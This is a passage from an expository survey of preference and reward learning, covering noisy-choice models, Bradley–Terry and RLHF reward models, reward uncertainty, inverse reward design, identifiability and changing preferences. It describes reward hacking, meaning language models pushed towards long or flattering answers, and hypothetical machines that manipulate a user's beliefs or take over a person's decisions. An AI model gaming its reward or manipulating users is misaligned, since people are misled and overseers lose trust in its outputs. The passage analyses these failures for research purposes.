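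For simplicity, suppose the person can only give this push or not push. The straight path has a reward of −4 because of the time it takes, and the bent path, which is longer, has −5. The machine starts out treating it as equally likely that the person does not care about the rug or that the person worries about spills on it, which would lower the reward of the straight path to −7. With β = 1, someone who does not care pushes with probability 0.27 and someone who worries pushes with probability 0.88. The push therefore raises the probability that the person worries from 50% to 77%, and the machine can use this estimate on every later trip. Most earlier systems changed the current path in response to a push but learned nothing about the reward.

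An instruction works in the same way, except that the options are the things the person could have said. Each instruction stands for all the behaviours consistent with it, so "keep off the rug" covers both taking the coffee round the rug and standing still. Suppose the machine considers two hypotheses equally likely: the person wants the coffee brought round the rug, or wants the machine to stand still. Under each hypothesis, the behaviour the person wants has a reward of 4 and the other has a reward of 0. "Keep off the rug" therefore has an average reward of 2 under both, which isn't enough to distinguish them. But the person could also have said "stay where you are", which has a reward of 0 under the first hypothesis and 4 under the second. The probability that they would choose "keep off the rug" is therefore 0.88 if they want coffee and 0.12 if they want the machine to stand still, so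 after hearing it the machine is 88% sure that it should bring the coffee. Linguists call this kind of inference, which depends on what the person could have said instead, pragmatic reasoning.

The scheme also covers evidence that people give unintentionally. If a room has a worn path and a spotless carpet, the people who live there have probably been avoiding the carpet. Switching the machine off is also a choice, because the person could have let it carry on. People tend to praise or blame a machine relative to what they expected of it, so the machine should treat blame as evidence that the person expected something better, not as a fixed negative reward. If the signals are independent given θ, the machine combines them by multiplying their probabilities.

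However, the set of options is usually a guess. If the person could not reach far enough to push the arm clear of the rug, a machine that assumes any push was possible will conclude that the person wanted the cup to travel over the edge of the rug. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a wrong model of the person, a problem called misspecification, may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

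### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

In a comparison, the machine shows the person two options, so there is no need to guess what the alternatives were. If the options have rewards r_A and r_B, and β = 1, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where the second form comes from dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of this kind in 1952, and it bears their names. Only the gap between the rewards matters. If the gap is 0, the person picks A half the time. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better option, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

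The machine can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap from how often people choose each option. If people prefer A in 88% of comparisons, the gap is about 2. If they always chose the better option, the machine could learn that A is better but not by how much.

A single comparison usually rules out less than a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If the person prefers a path round the rug to a path across it, and never makes mistakes, the machine can discard every reward function that favours crossing. But both paths end at the goal, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether the person wants the machine to get there. A demonstration that ends at the goal does provide that evidence, because the person could have stopped somewhere else.

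### Reward models for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the training of language models. It has three steps:

1. People see pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A program trains a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces −log P(chosen over rejected).
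3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The second step infers a reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. The program can calculate the probability of a choice from the scores of two finished answers, so it avoids the planning that takes so much computation in IRL.

In the notation of Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the third step looks for the policy π that maximises

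E[r(x, y)] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

except that they write β for the quantity called τ here. In this expression x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_ref is the original model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' distributions over answers are apart. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ). A small τ lets the language model go a long way in pursuit of a high score.

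The reward model gives a single best estimate, with no indication that its score for an answer unlike anything in the data is less reliable than its score for a familiar one. Optimisation makes this problem worse. If a thousand answers are equally good but their scores contain random errors, the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error in its favour. Training can push a language model towards such answers, which is one form of reward hacking. Known results include needlessly long answers and answers that flatter the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that earlier methods model uncertainty about preferences while learning the reward but discard it while optimising the policy.

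This does not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's proof that a machine expecting no more evidence can act on the average reward function, because the proof assumes that the machine's belief about the reward is correct. A single fitted network does not give the average reward under a correct belief, and its scores for unfamiliar answers depend on how it happens to extrapolate. Developers can also usually collect more comparisons, and knowing where the reward model is unsure helps them choose which ones to collect. Some researchers would go further and replace RLHF with an assistance game, in which the machine keeps learning about the reward while it works.

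### Keeping a distribution over rewards

One way to represent uncertainty is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble. Their scores should be similar for answers that resemble the training data and differ for other answers. Another way is to use a Bayesian reward model, in which most of the network stays fixed and the program computes a posterior distribution over the weights of the last layer. This gives the reward of each answer a mean and a variance.

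The designer must then turn this distribution into a score for training. Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members give a suspicious answer a score of 3 and two give it −3, while all ten give an ordinary answer 1.5. The suspicious answer ranks higher if the designer uses the average score (1.8 against 1.5) but lower if the designer uses the worst score (−3 against 1.5). A third common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average to penalise disagreement among the members.

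Hahami and colleagues showed that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

effective reward = −τ × log E[exp(−r/τ)]

As τ grows, the formula approaches the average score, and as τ approaches zero, it approaches the worst score. With τ = 10, the suspicious answer gets 1.48, just below the ordinary one, and with τ = 1 it gets −1.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by 2τ. The example's scores do not, and with τ = 0.5 this shortcut gives −4.6, lower than any ensemble member's score. The researchers still recommend the shortcut as a default because typical ensembles have between three and ten members, too few to estimate the distribution's finer shape. With five members, even the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71%.

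In the derivation, an adversary can shift the distribution towards low rewards but is penalised for doing so. Starting from a Bayesian model of optimal behaviour instead reverses the signs, so that uncertainty *raises* the effective reward. Uncertainty therefore justifies caution only under the further assumption that errors in the reward model are likely to do harm. This assumption is reasonable in RLHF because optimisation selects for answers whose scores are too high.

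Neither approach helps if the uncertainty estimates are wrong. Members of an ensemble learn from the same comparisons and can make the same mistakes. When they do, the variance is small even though they are wrong. Much therefore depends on how different the members are. According to a review in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles whose members have small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in the last layer.

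Distributional preference learning deals with another kind of uncertainty, one that more data does not remove. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace it to hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

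Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. The average change is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the answer without it a reward that is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The formula treats how often people choose an answer as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. That works if everyone has the same preferences and makes random mistakes, but here the students have different preferences and nobody made a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

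Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which. The text of the answers could explain 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined, which suggested that the model lacked information about how the answers had been judged. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. Learning the distribution was not enough to improve on this. One version of the new model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts when it used average rewards, but for only 13.4% when it scored each answer near the bottom of its distribution.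 Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

Recent work applies the same idea during training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) optimises the policy using uncertainty estimates from ensembles or from prompts to a language model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), the reward model gives each score a calibrated interval, and training puts less weight on uncertain scores. Experiments on three preference datasets showed better calibration, less reward hacking and better final answers than with standard training or with methods that ignore uncertainty.

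A system can also apply caution after training, when it writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. This should keep the system from choosing many answers with inflated scores, although unusual answers that are better will also lose points. It is less clear which measure of uncertainty works best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares existing designs within one framework and examines how architecture and training settings affect the quality of their estimates.

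### Choosing what to ask

A machine that tracks its uncertainty can ask questions to reduce it. The standard measure of a question's value is its expected information gain, or how much the answer would reduce the machine's uncertainty about θ on average. To calculate it, the machine takes its uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if it knew θ.

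In the kitchen example, the person's favourite drink has a reward of 3, the other drink 2 and going without 0. The machine considers coffee and tea equally likely to be the favourite, and β = 1. If it asks "coffee or tea?", both answers are equally likely, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If it knew θ, it could predict the answer with 73% accuracy, and the uncertainty would be 0.84 bits. The answer is therefore expected to provide 0.16 bits of information about θ. "Coffee or nothing?" would provide only about 0.013 bits, because coffee lovers and tea lovers would both usually choose coffee.

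The question with the least predictable answer may not be informative. If the machine offers two identical cups of coffee, the person's choice is completely unpredictable but contains no information about θ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists the unpredictability of the answer as a common score for choosing comparisons, alongside information gain and the variance of the reward gap. It also describes methods that direct questions to people with relevant expertise.

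A machine can use the same calculation to choose which type of evidence to ask for. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, the machine did best by asking for demonstrations first, when it knew little, and comparisons later, to refine its estimate. A designer can also reduce the value of each request according to how much of the person's time it takes.

For language models, careful selection of comparisons has been less successful than the theory suggests. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses the fact that some pairs of answers are more informative than others, and proves a bound on the number of comparisons needed that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, whereas earlier methods mainly had worst-case guarantees. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with a method that looked for prompts on which the language model was unsure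 and then filtered the pairs of answers by the gap between their scores. On the same budget, random choice was hard to beat. A likely explanation is that modern models already write varied and relevant answers, so a random pair is informative too. Information gain may matter more where each question is burdensome, as when a machine has to interrupt someone at work.

### A written reward is also evidence

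Writing down a reward function is also a choice, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. The paper calls this function a proxy and assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind.

In the paper's main example, an engineer builds a machine that has to travel to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards it for reaching the target quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. The machine later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, so a machine that follows the function literally drives straight into it.

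A machine that uses inverse reward design takes into account what the engineer could have learned from her tests. The training environment had no lava, so a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. The missing penalty is therefore not evidence that she considers lava harmless. The penalty for grass did affect behaviour in the tests, so there is more reason to rely on it.

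To make this precise, let w̃ be the weights the engineer wrote, w the weights she really has in mind, and φ̃ the feature totals that a machine with weights w̃ produces on average in the training environment. The probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to exp(β × w · φ̃), so Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she might have written. This is the scheme for noisy choices again. The options are reward functions, and each stands for the behaviour it produces in the training environment. The amount of lava in φ̃ is zero for every possible proxy, so the lava weight drops out of the calculation and keeps its prior distribution.

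Z(w) is hard to compute because the machine must solve a planning problem for each proxy. The researchers tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second takes the behaviour that the engineer's proxy produces in the training environment, treats it as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and applies maximum-entropy IRL. β is larger when the machine assumes the engineer is better at writing rewards.

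Suppose a direct route through lava is worth −5 before counting the lava, a detour around it is worth −7, and the machine assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10. The average lava weight is 0, so a machine that maximises average reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell's team instead had the machine sample reward functions from its posterior and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. The direct route then scores −15 and the detour −7, so the machine takes the detour.

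One problem with planning for the worst case is that the result depends on where the zero point of each feature lies. Shifting every feature by a constant can change which plan is best in the worst case, although it does not change which plan is best on average. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average behaviour in the training environment worked best.

The experiments used small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the machine could recognise lava but had no reliable weight for it. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every type of terrain in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The machine headed for a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the machine received only 50 numbers describing each square, and the engineer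 fitted her reward function to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. In each case, the machine entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally.

Performance was much worse when the engineer's reward function relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of these labels, which hid the fact that it was new. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the candidate reward functions include a good approximation of the true one. No real designer took part. The researchers picked the engineer's reward function at random in the simpler versions of the experiments and chose its values themselves in the harder ones, so the results do not show how well the method would cope with real designers' mistakes.

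A machine that avoids whatever the designer did not consider will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expected that it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer questions. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), describes another way to gather more evidence. The designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the machine treats each one as an observation of the same true reward. This took designers less effort and led to better performance than writing one function for all the environments.

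### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers of language models also give them written guidance. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It regards instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, but not the only one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

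This resembles the approach of Jeon, Milli and Dragan, which treats an instruction as strong evidence but lets other evidence qualify it. It also resembles inverse reward design. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI asks its models to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences, and to approach instructions from developers and from OpenAI in the same way, "including those in this document". OpenAI thus asks its models to interpret even its own rules in light of what the company meant.

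The Model Spec is written guidance, not a computed belief over rewards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior", but it is formal as a published set of rules, not in the mathematical sense. It does not define a set of candidate reward functions, a prior, or the probability that a person with given preferences would give a particular instruction. A trained model may represent some uncertainty about what a user wants, but the Spec provides no posterior to inspect or check for calibration.

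OpenAI does not want its models to treat a prediction of what a user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made", whereas a machine that simply maximised expected reward given its beliefs would act on such a prediction whenever it was confident enough. OpenAI relies on training to make its models follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

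## What behaviour cannot settle about preferences

The methods described so far assume that a person has a reward function and that enough evidence will reveal it. There are three reasons to doubt this. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. A choice alone does not show whether it was a mistake. And people may not have a fixed reward function.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

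A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Ng and Russell's test for optimal behaviour cannot rule out a reward of zero everywhere, whatever the person does.

Noisily rational choice does rule it out, because someone with nothing to gain from any option would choose at random, and a coffee lover who makes coffee on 73% of mornings does not. But another ambiguity remains, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

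R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change, called potential shaping, never alters which policies are best. After discounting, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy.

In the kitchen example, let a hot kettle have a potential of 2 and everything else a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

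| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Heating works | −1 | 0.8 |
| Heating fails | −1 | −1 |
| Making coffee | 3 | 1 |
| Making tea | 2 | 0 |
| Going without, kettle hot | 0 | −2 |
| Going without, kettle cold | 0 | 0 |

The original rewards describe someone who finds heating the water a bother and loves coffee, while the shaped rewards describe someone who enjoys heating the water and likes coffee only a little. Under both, heating a cold kettle has a value of 1.57 and coffee is worth 1 more than tea, so the two people are equally likely to make any given choice.

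Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculate how much a noisily rational policy leaves undetermined about the rewards in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find, one for each action in each state. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 numbers are the values of the states, and whatever values the machine chooses, it can find rewards that fit the policy. Economists knew of this problem too, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* traces the result to work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

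The ambiguity is harmless while circumstances stay the same, but it can matter when they change. Suppose the machine learns one reward for the act of heating, whether or not it works. In the shaped version, this reward averages 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. Now the kettle wears out and works only one time in ten. Under the original rewards, one more attempt is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = −0.73, so the person should go without. Under the shaped rewards, it is worth at least 0.62 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.71, so a machine acting for this person would keep switching the kettle on.

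### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of each kind would leave undecided. Russell was one of the co-authors. Their main results are as follows:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
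| A noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, and shifting reward between the possible results of an action while its average stays the same |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards of steps that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of trajectories | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any pieces | At least the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and sign |

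Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how strongly people prefer one option to the other. This inference holds only if people make mistakes in exactly the pattern the formula assumes.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the machine will do with the reward function. If it only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned, most of these data sources are enough. Error-free comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain results, because they show only the order of the person's preferences, and the machine can't work out from that whether coffee is worth the risk of a failed kettle.

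Applying a learned reward function in a new environment is harder. Skalse and colleagues proved that if actions have different effects there, a reward function learned from behaviour in the old environment can be almost arbitrarily wrong. The proof allows rewards to depend on an action's result as well as the action itself, so there are more ways for the learned function to be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps if each resolves ambiguities that the others leave, but within one environment most kinds leave similar ambiguities.

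Watching the person in more than one environment is more promising. In the kitchen, the worn-out kettle would settle the question, since someone who finds heating a bother would usually give up and someone who enjoys it would usually carry on. Cao and colleagues proved a general version for a machine that sees the policies of two noisily rational people with the same reward function but different discount factors, or in environments where actions have different effects. Each pair of a state and an action gives one equation, and each state has two unknown values, one for each person. If the actions differ enough in their effects, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward, which does not affect behaviour.

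The theorem assumes a known level of noise in people's choices. The environments must also differ in ways that distinguish the true reward from other rewards. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments cannot identify the true reward if shaping it with one potential in the first and another in the second produces the same reward function. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the inferred rewards.

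The machine may not need to identify the reward function fully. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that a partially identified reward function can transfer to new environments if the training environments are different enough. The choice of training environment matters even when the environments look similar. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that have the same features in different layouts. Teaching in one produces a reward function that works in both, while teaching in the other leaves more reward functions possible and can produce one that fails in the first.

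### Goals and mistakes

All of these results assume that the machine knows how people turn preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if it has to learn that as well. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The machine observes only the resulting policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

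Suppose a chess player leaves her queen undefended and loses. She probably wanted to win and overlooked the threat. She might also have wanted to lose, perhaps to encourage a child, and more games could help to distinguish these explanations. But no number of games can rule out a third explanation, that she wants to lose and always picks the move that seems worst for losing. She would make the same moves if she wanted to win and always picked the move that seemed best for winning, provided she looked two moves ahead in both cases. A machine that believed the third explanation would try to help her lose.

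Every planner p has an opposite planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational. Asking the player what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also an action, and an anti-rational player who wanted to lose would say that she wanted to win.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The program for the opposite pair only has to add two minus signs, so it is hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

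- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An accurate account is likely to be much longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A machine that preferred short programs would therefore tend to reject the right explanation. Without any assumption about the planner, every reward function remains possible, so whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

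The simplicity argument is less certain than the algebra. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language a single symbol could stand for the correct pair. The claim that accurate accounts are long also rests on evidence from psychology rather than proof. But in any ordinary programming language, neither point helps the machine choose between a pair and its opposite.

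Knowing how a person decides, as well as what they do, might help. In an example from the paper, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and judge from his confident manner that she will lose. The two calculations lead to the same choice, but someone who could inspect her calculation might see which one she used. They would have to know which part of it represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and working that out in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

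### How small errors distort the result

In practice, IRL programs avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a planner, usually a noisily rational one. This assumption is only roughly true, and people's systematic mistakes can badly mislead the machine. Suppose a person loves coffee but never thinks ahead. When the kettle is cold, they consider only the bother of heating it and usually go without. For someone with foresight, heating it would be worthwhile if coffee had a reward above about 1.23, since −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.23 is roughly zero. A machine that assumes foresight therefore infers that the reward is lower than this, although it is really 3, and assigns a higher probability to that conclusion with each further morning.

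In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate set out a general way to study such errors. The person's behaviour comes from one model of choice, but the machine assumes another and finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy under its own model. They asked how far this reward function can be from the person's true one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured that distance on a scale from 0, where the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart.

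If the machine has the wrong β but everything else is right, it still ranks policies the same way, because the error only multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number. This holds when the data is unlimited and the machine is free to rescale the rewards, which the machine in the kitchen example couldn't do because it had only two fixed hypotheses.

Errors in the discount factor are much worse. Skalse and Abate proved that any error, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. To see why, suppose a person can go straight home, for a reward of 0, or stop at a bakery first. Stopping has a reward of 0, and arriving home with bread has a reward of 1. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9, so the person takes it. A machine that assumes 0.91 could explain this choice with a reward of −900 for stopping and 990 for arriving with bread, because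 −900 + 0.91 × 990 is also 0.9. But at the person's real discount factor, these rewards make the detour worth −900 + 0.9 × 990 = −9, so going straight home would be better.

Small errors about how the world works can cause the same problem. In another of their examples, two reward functions are equivalent on a slippery floor, where a step may slide diagonally, but on a dry floor one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. Errors in the observed policy matter too. Someone with a very faint preference for coffee and someone with a very faint preference for tea both choose almost at random, so a slight error in measuring how often they choose each drink can reverse the inferred preference.

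These are worst-case results. Few people would assign −900 to stopping at a bakery, and a prior that favours moderate rewards would make the machine unlikely to choose that explanation. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of candidate rewards could reduce the problem, provided the set still includes the true one. So the theorems show that the data and the model of choice alone do not guarantee a good answer, but they do not show how often the answer will be bad. The later *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has results on discount factors and the effects of actions that cover most models of behaviour.

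*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. The result holds if some reward function close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour, as when the person is slightly mistaken about the aim of the task or is noisier than the machine expects. The learned reward function then transfers to new environments about as well as the person does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The result does not cover people who never make mistakes, because the reward is identifiable only when a person's choices are noisy.

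Missing information can also make good decisions look like mistakes. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something they saw at the bedside that never entered the patient's record. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing data may be a better explanation than odd preferences.

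### Assumptions about people and learned biases

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the inference is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. The paper's term for these is normative assumptions, and a machine could have them too. The assumption that people usually act *for* their goals and not against them, which few people would object to, is enough to reject the anti-rational chess player.

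That assumption settles only the extreme cases. If the machine sees that the person who leaves the kettle cold happily makes coffee whenever it is already hot, it can reject the idea that the person dislikes coffee. It might infer that the person fails to think ahead. But someone who thinks ahead would also leave the kettle cold if heating it were enough of a bother, with a reward below about −2.4. A reminder would help someone who fails to think ahead but annoy someone who finds heating the kettle too much bother. Both act for their goals, so the machine needs a more specific assumption about what kinds of mistakes people make.

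One option is to build biases that psychologists have documented, such as short-sighted planning, into the model of the person and infer their strength together with the preferences, as Owain Evans and colleagues did in 2015. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that such a list may leave out important biases. They favour models of resource rationality, in which people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so that many biases follow from one principle. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this will be easy, because calling a bias a good use of limited resources requires a view of what the person was trying to achieve. They also warn against assuming that human goals match those of evolution.

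Recent papers model specific limits on human decision-making. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses decisions that look irrational to infer how a person's memory fails. It assumes that the person understands how the environment works and that the machine has a correct model of it, and its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic cases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies people who notice only part of a scene while trying to reach a goal without hitting cones or parked cars. For comparison, the researchers applied standard IRL to simulated behaviour of this kind and allowed the inferred reward to include a bonus for crossing patches of ice. Standard IRL can therefore interpret a failure to notice the ice as a liking for it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still learning the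 task, without the usual assumption that the person's policy stays fixed. Its assumptions are weaker than noisy rationality.

Another option is to learn people's biases from data, as Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019. Their program represents the planner with a flexible model instead of a fixed formula. It can start from noisy rationality and adjust the planner to fit what people do, or it can first learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known. The first method works only if the person is fairly close to noisily rational. The second works only if someone knows what the person wanted in the training tasks and the person makes similar mistakes elsewhere. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, without some limit on the kinds of error people can make, nothing ensures that the program learns the right ones.

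The replies refute the claim that behaviour reveals nothing about preferences, but they do not show that a machine could learn everything about preferences from observation. A machine can infer them well where people agree about what counts as a mistake. But people might disagree about whether a smoker who says he wants to quit is making a mistake when he smokes. In that case, a machine could not tell from more data about what he does whether his smoking or his words express what he wants.

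### Preferences that change

So far θ has been unknown but fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, study what happens when θ changes over time and the machine can affect the change. In their model, each step leads to a new state and a new θ, and the machine's actions may affect both. The same event can then have different rewards depending on which version of the person evaluates it.

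In the paper's main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one has a reward of −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and each one after that has a reward of 100. If the machine keeps showing them, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A machine that maximises total reward, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore always convert him if it has more than two steps. According to the paper, recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning have this kind of objective, since they count each click according to what the user likes at the time.

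Using Bob's initial preferences instead would protect him here. But if the machine had met Bob when he was already a believer, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start and then encourages the unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed then, even though he might later have questioned them.

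The mathematics does not show which Bob should count. The numbers could be exactly the same if the example involved a child who hates violin lessons at first and later loves them, but many people would approve of that influence. The paper also adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet.

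Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each one either encouraged influence that people might not want or restricted the machine so much that it would do nothing in many settings. Making the machine plan over a shorter period can reduce its incentive to change people, but it can also create incentives for other kinds of influence. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

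Irrational behaviour gives the machine a further reason to interfere. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person pursues their goals badly, a machine that maximises the person's reward can increase that reward by taking over their decisions. A reward function for outcomes does not penalise this unless it also includes the person's wish to run their own life.

### Whether preferences are the right target

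Some critics think the problem is choosing preferences as the target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a machine, so the machine cannot simply discover them. If success means satisfying the preferences people express, a machine can succeed either by respecting their judgment or by shaping what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the idea that a utility function can represent what people care about. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Suppose someone can't decide between a job abroad and a job near an elderly parent. If the two were exactly equal, an extra €100 a year for one of them would be enough to decide it. Usually it would not, which suggests that the person has no common scale for comparing them. Preferences are then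 incomplete, and a machine that assigns each job a single number implies a ranking or a tie that the person has not arrived at.

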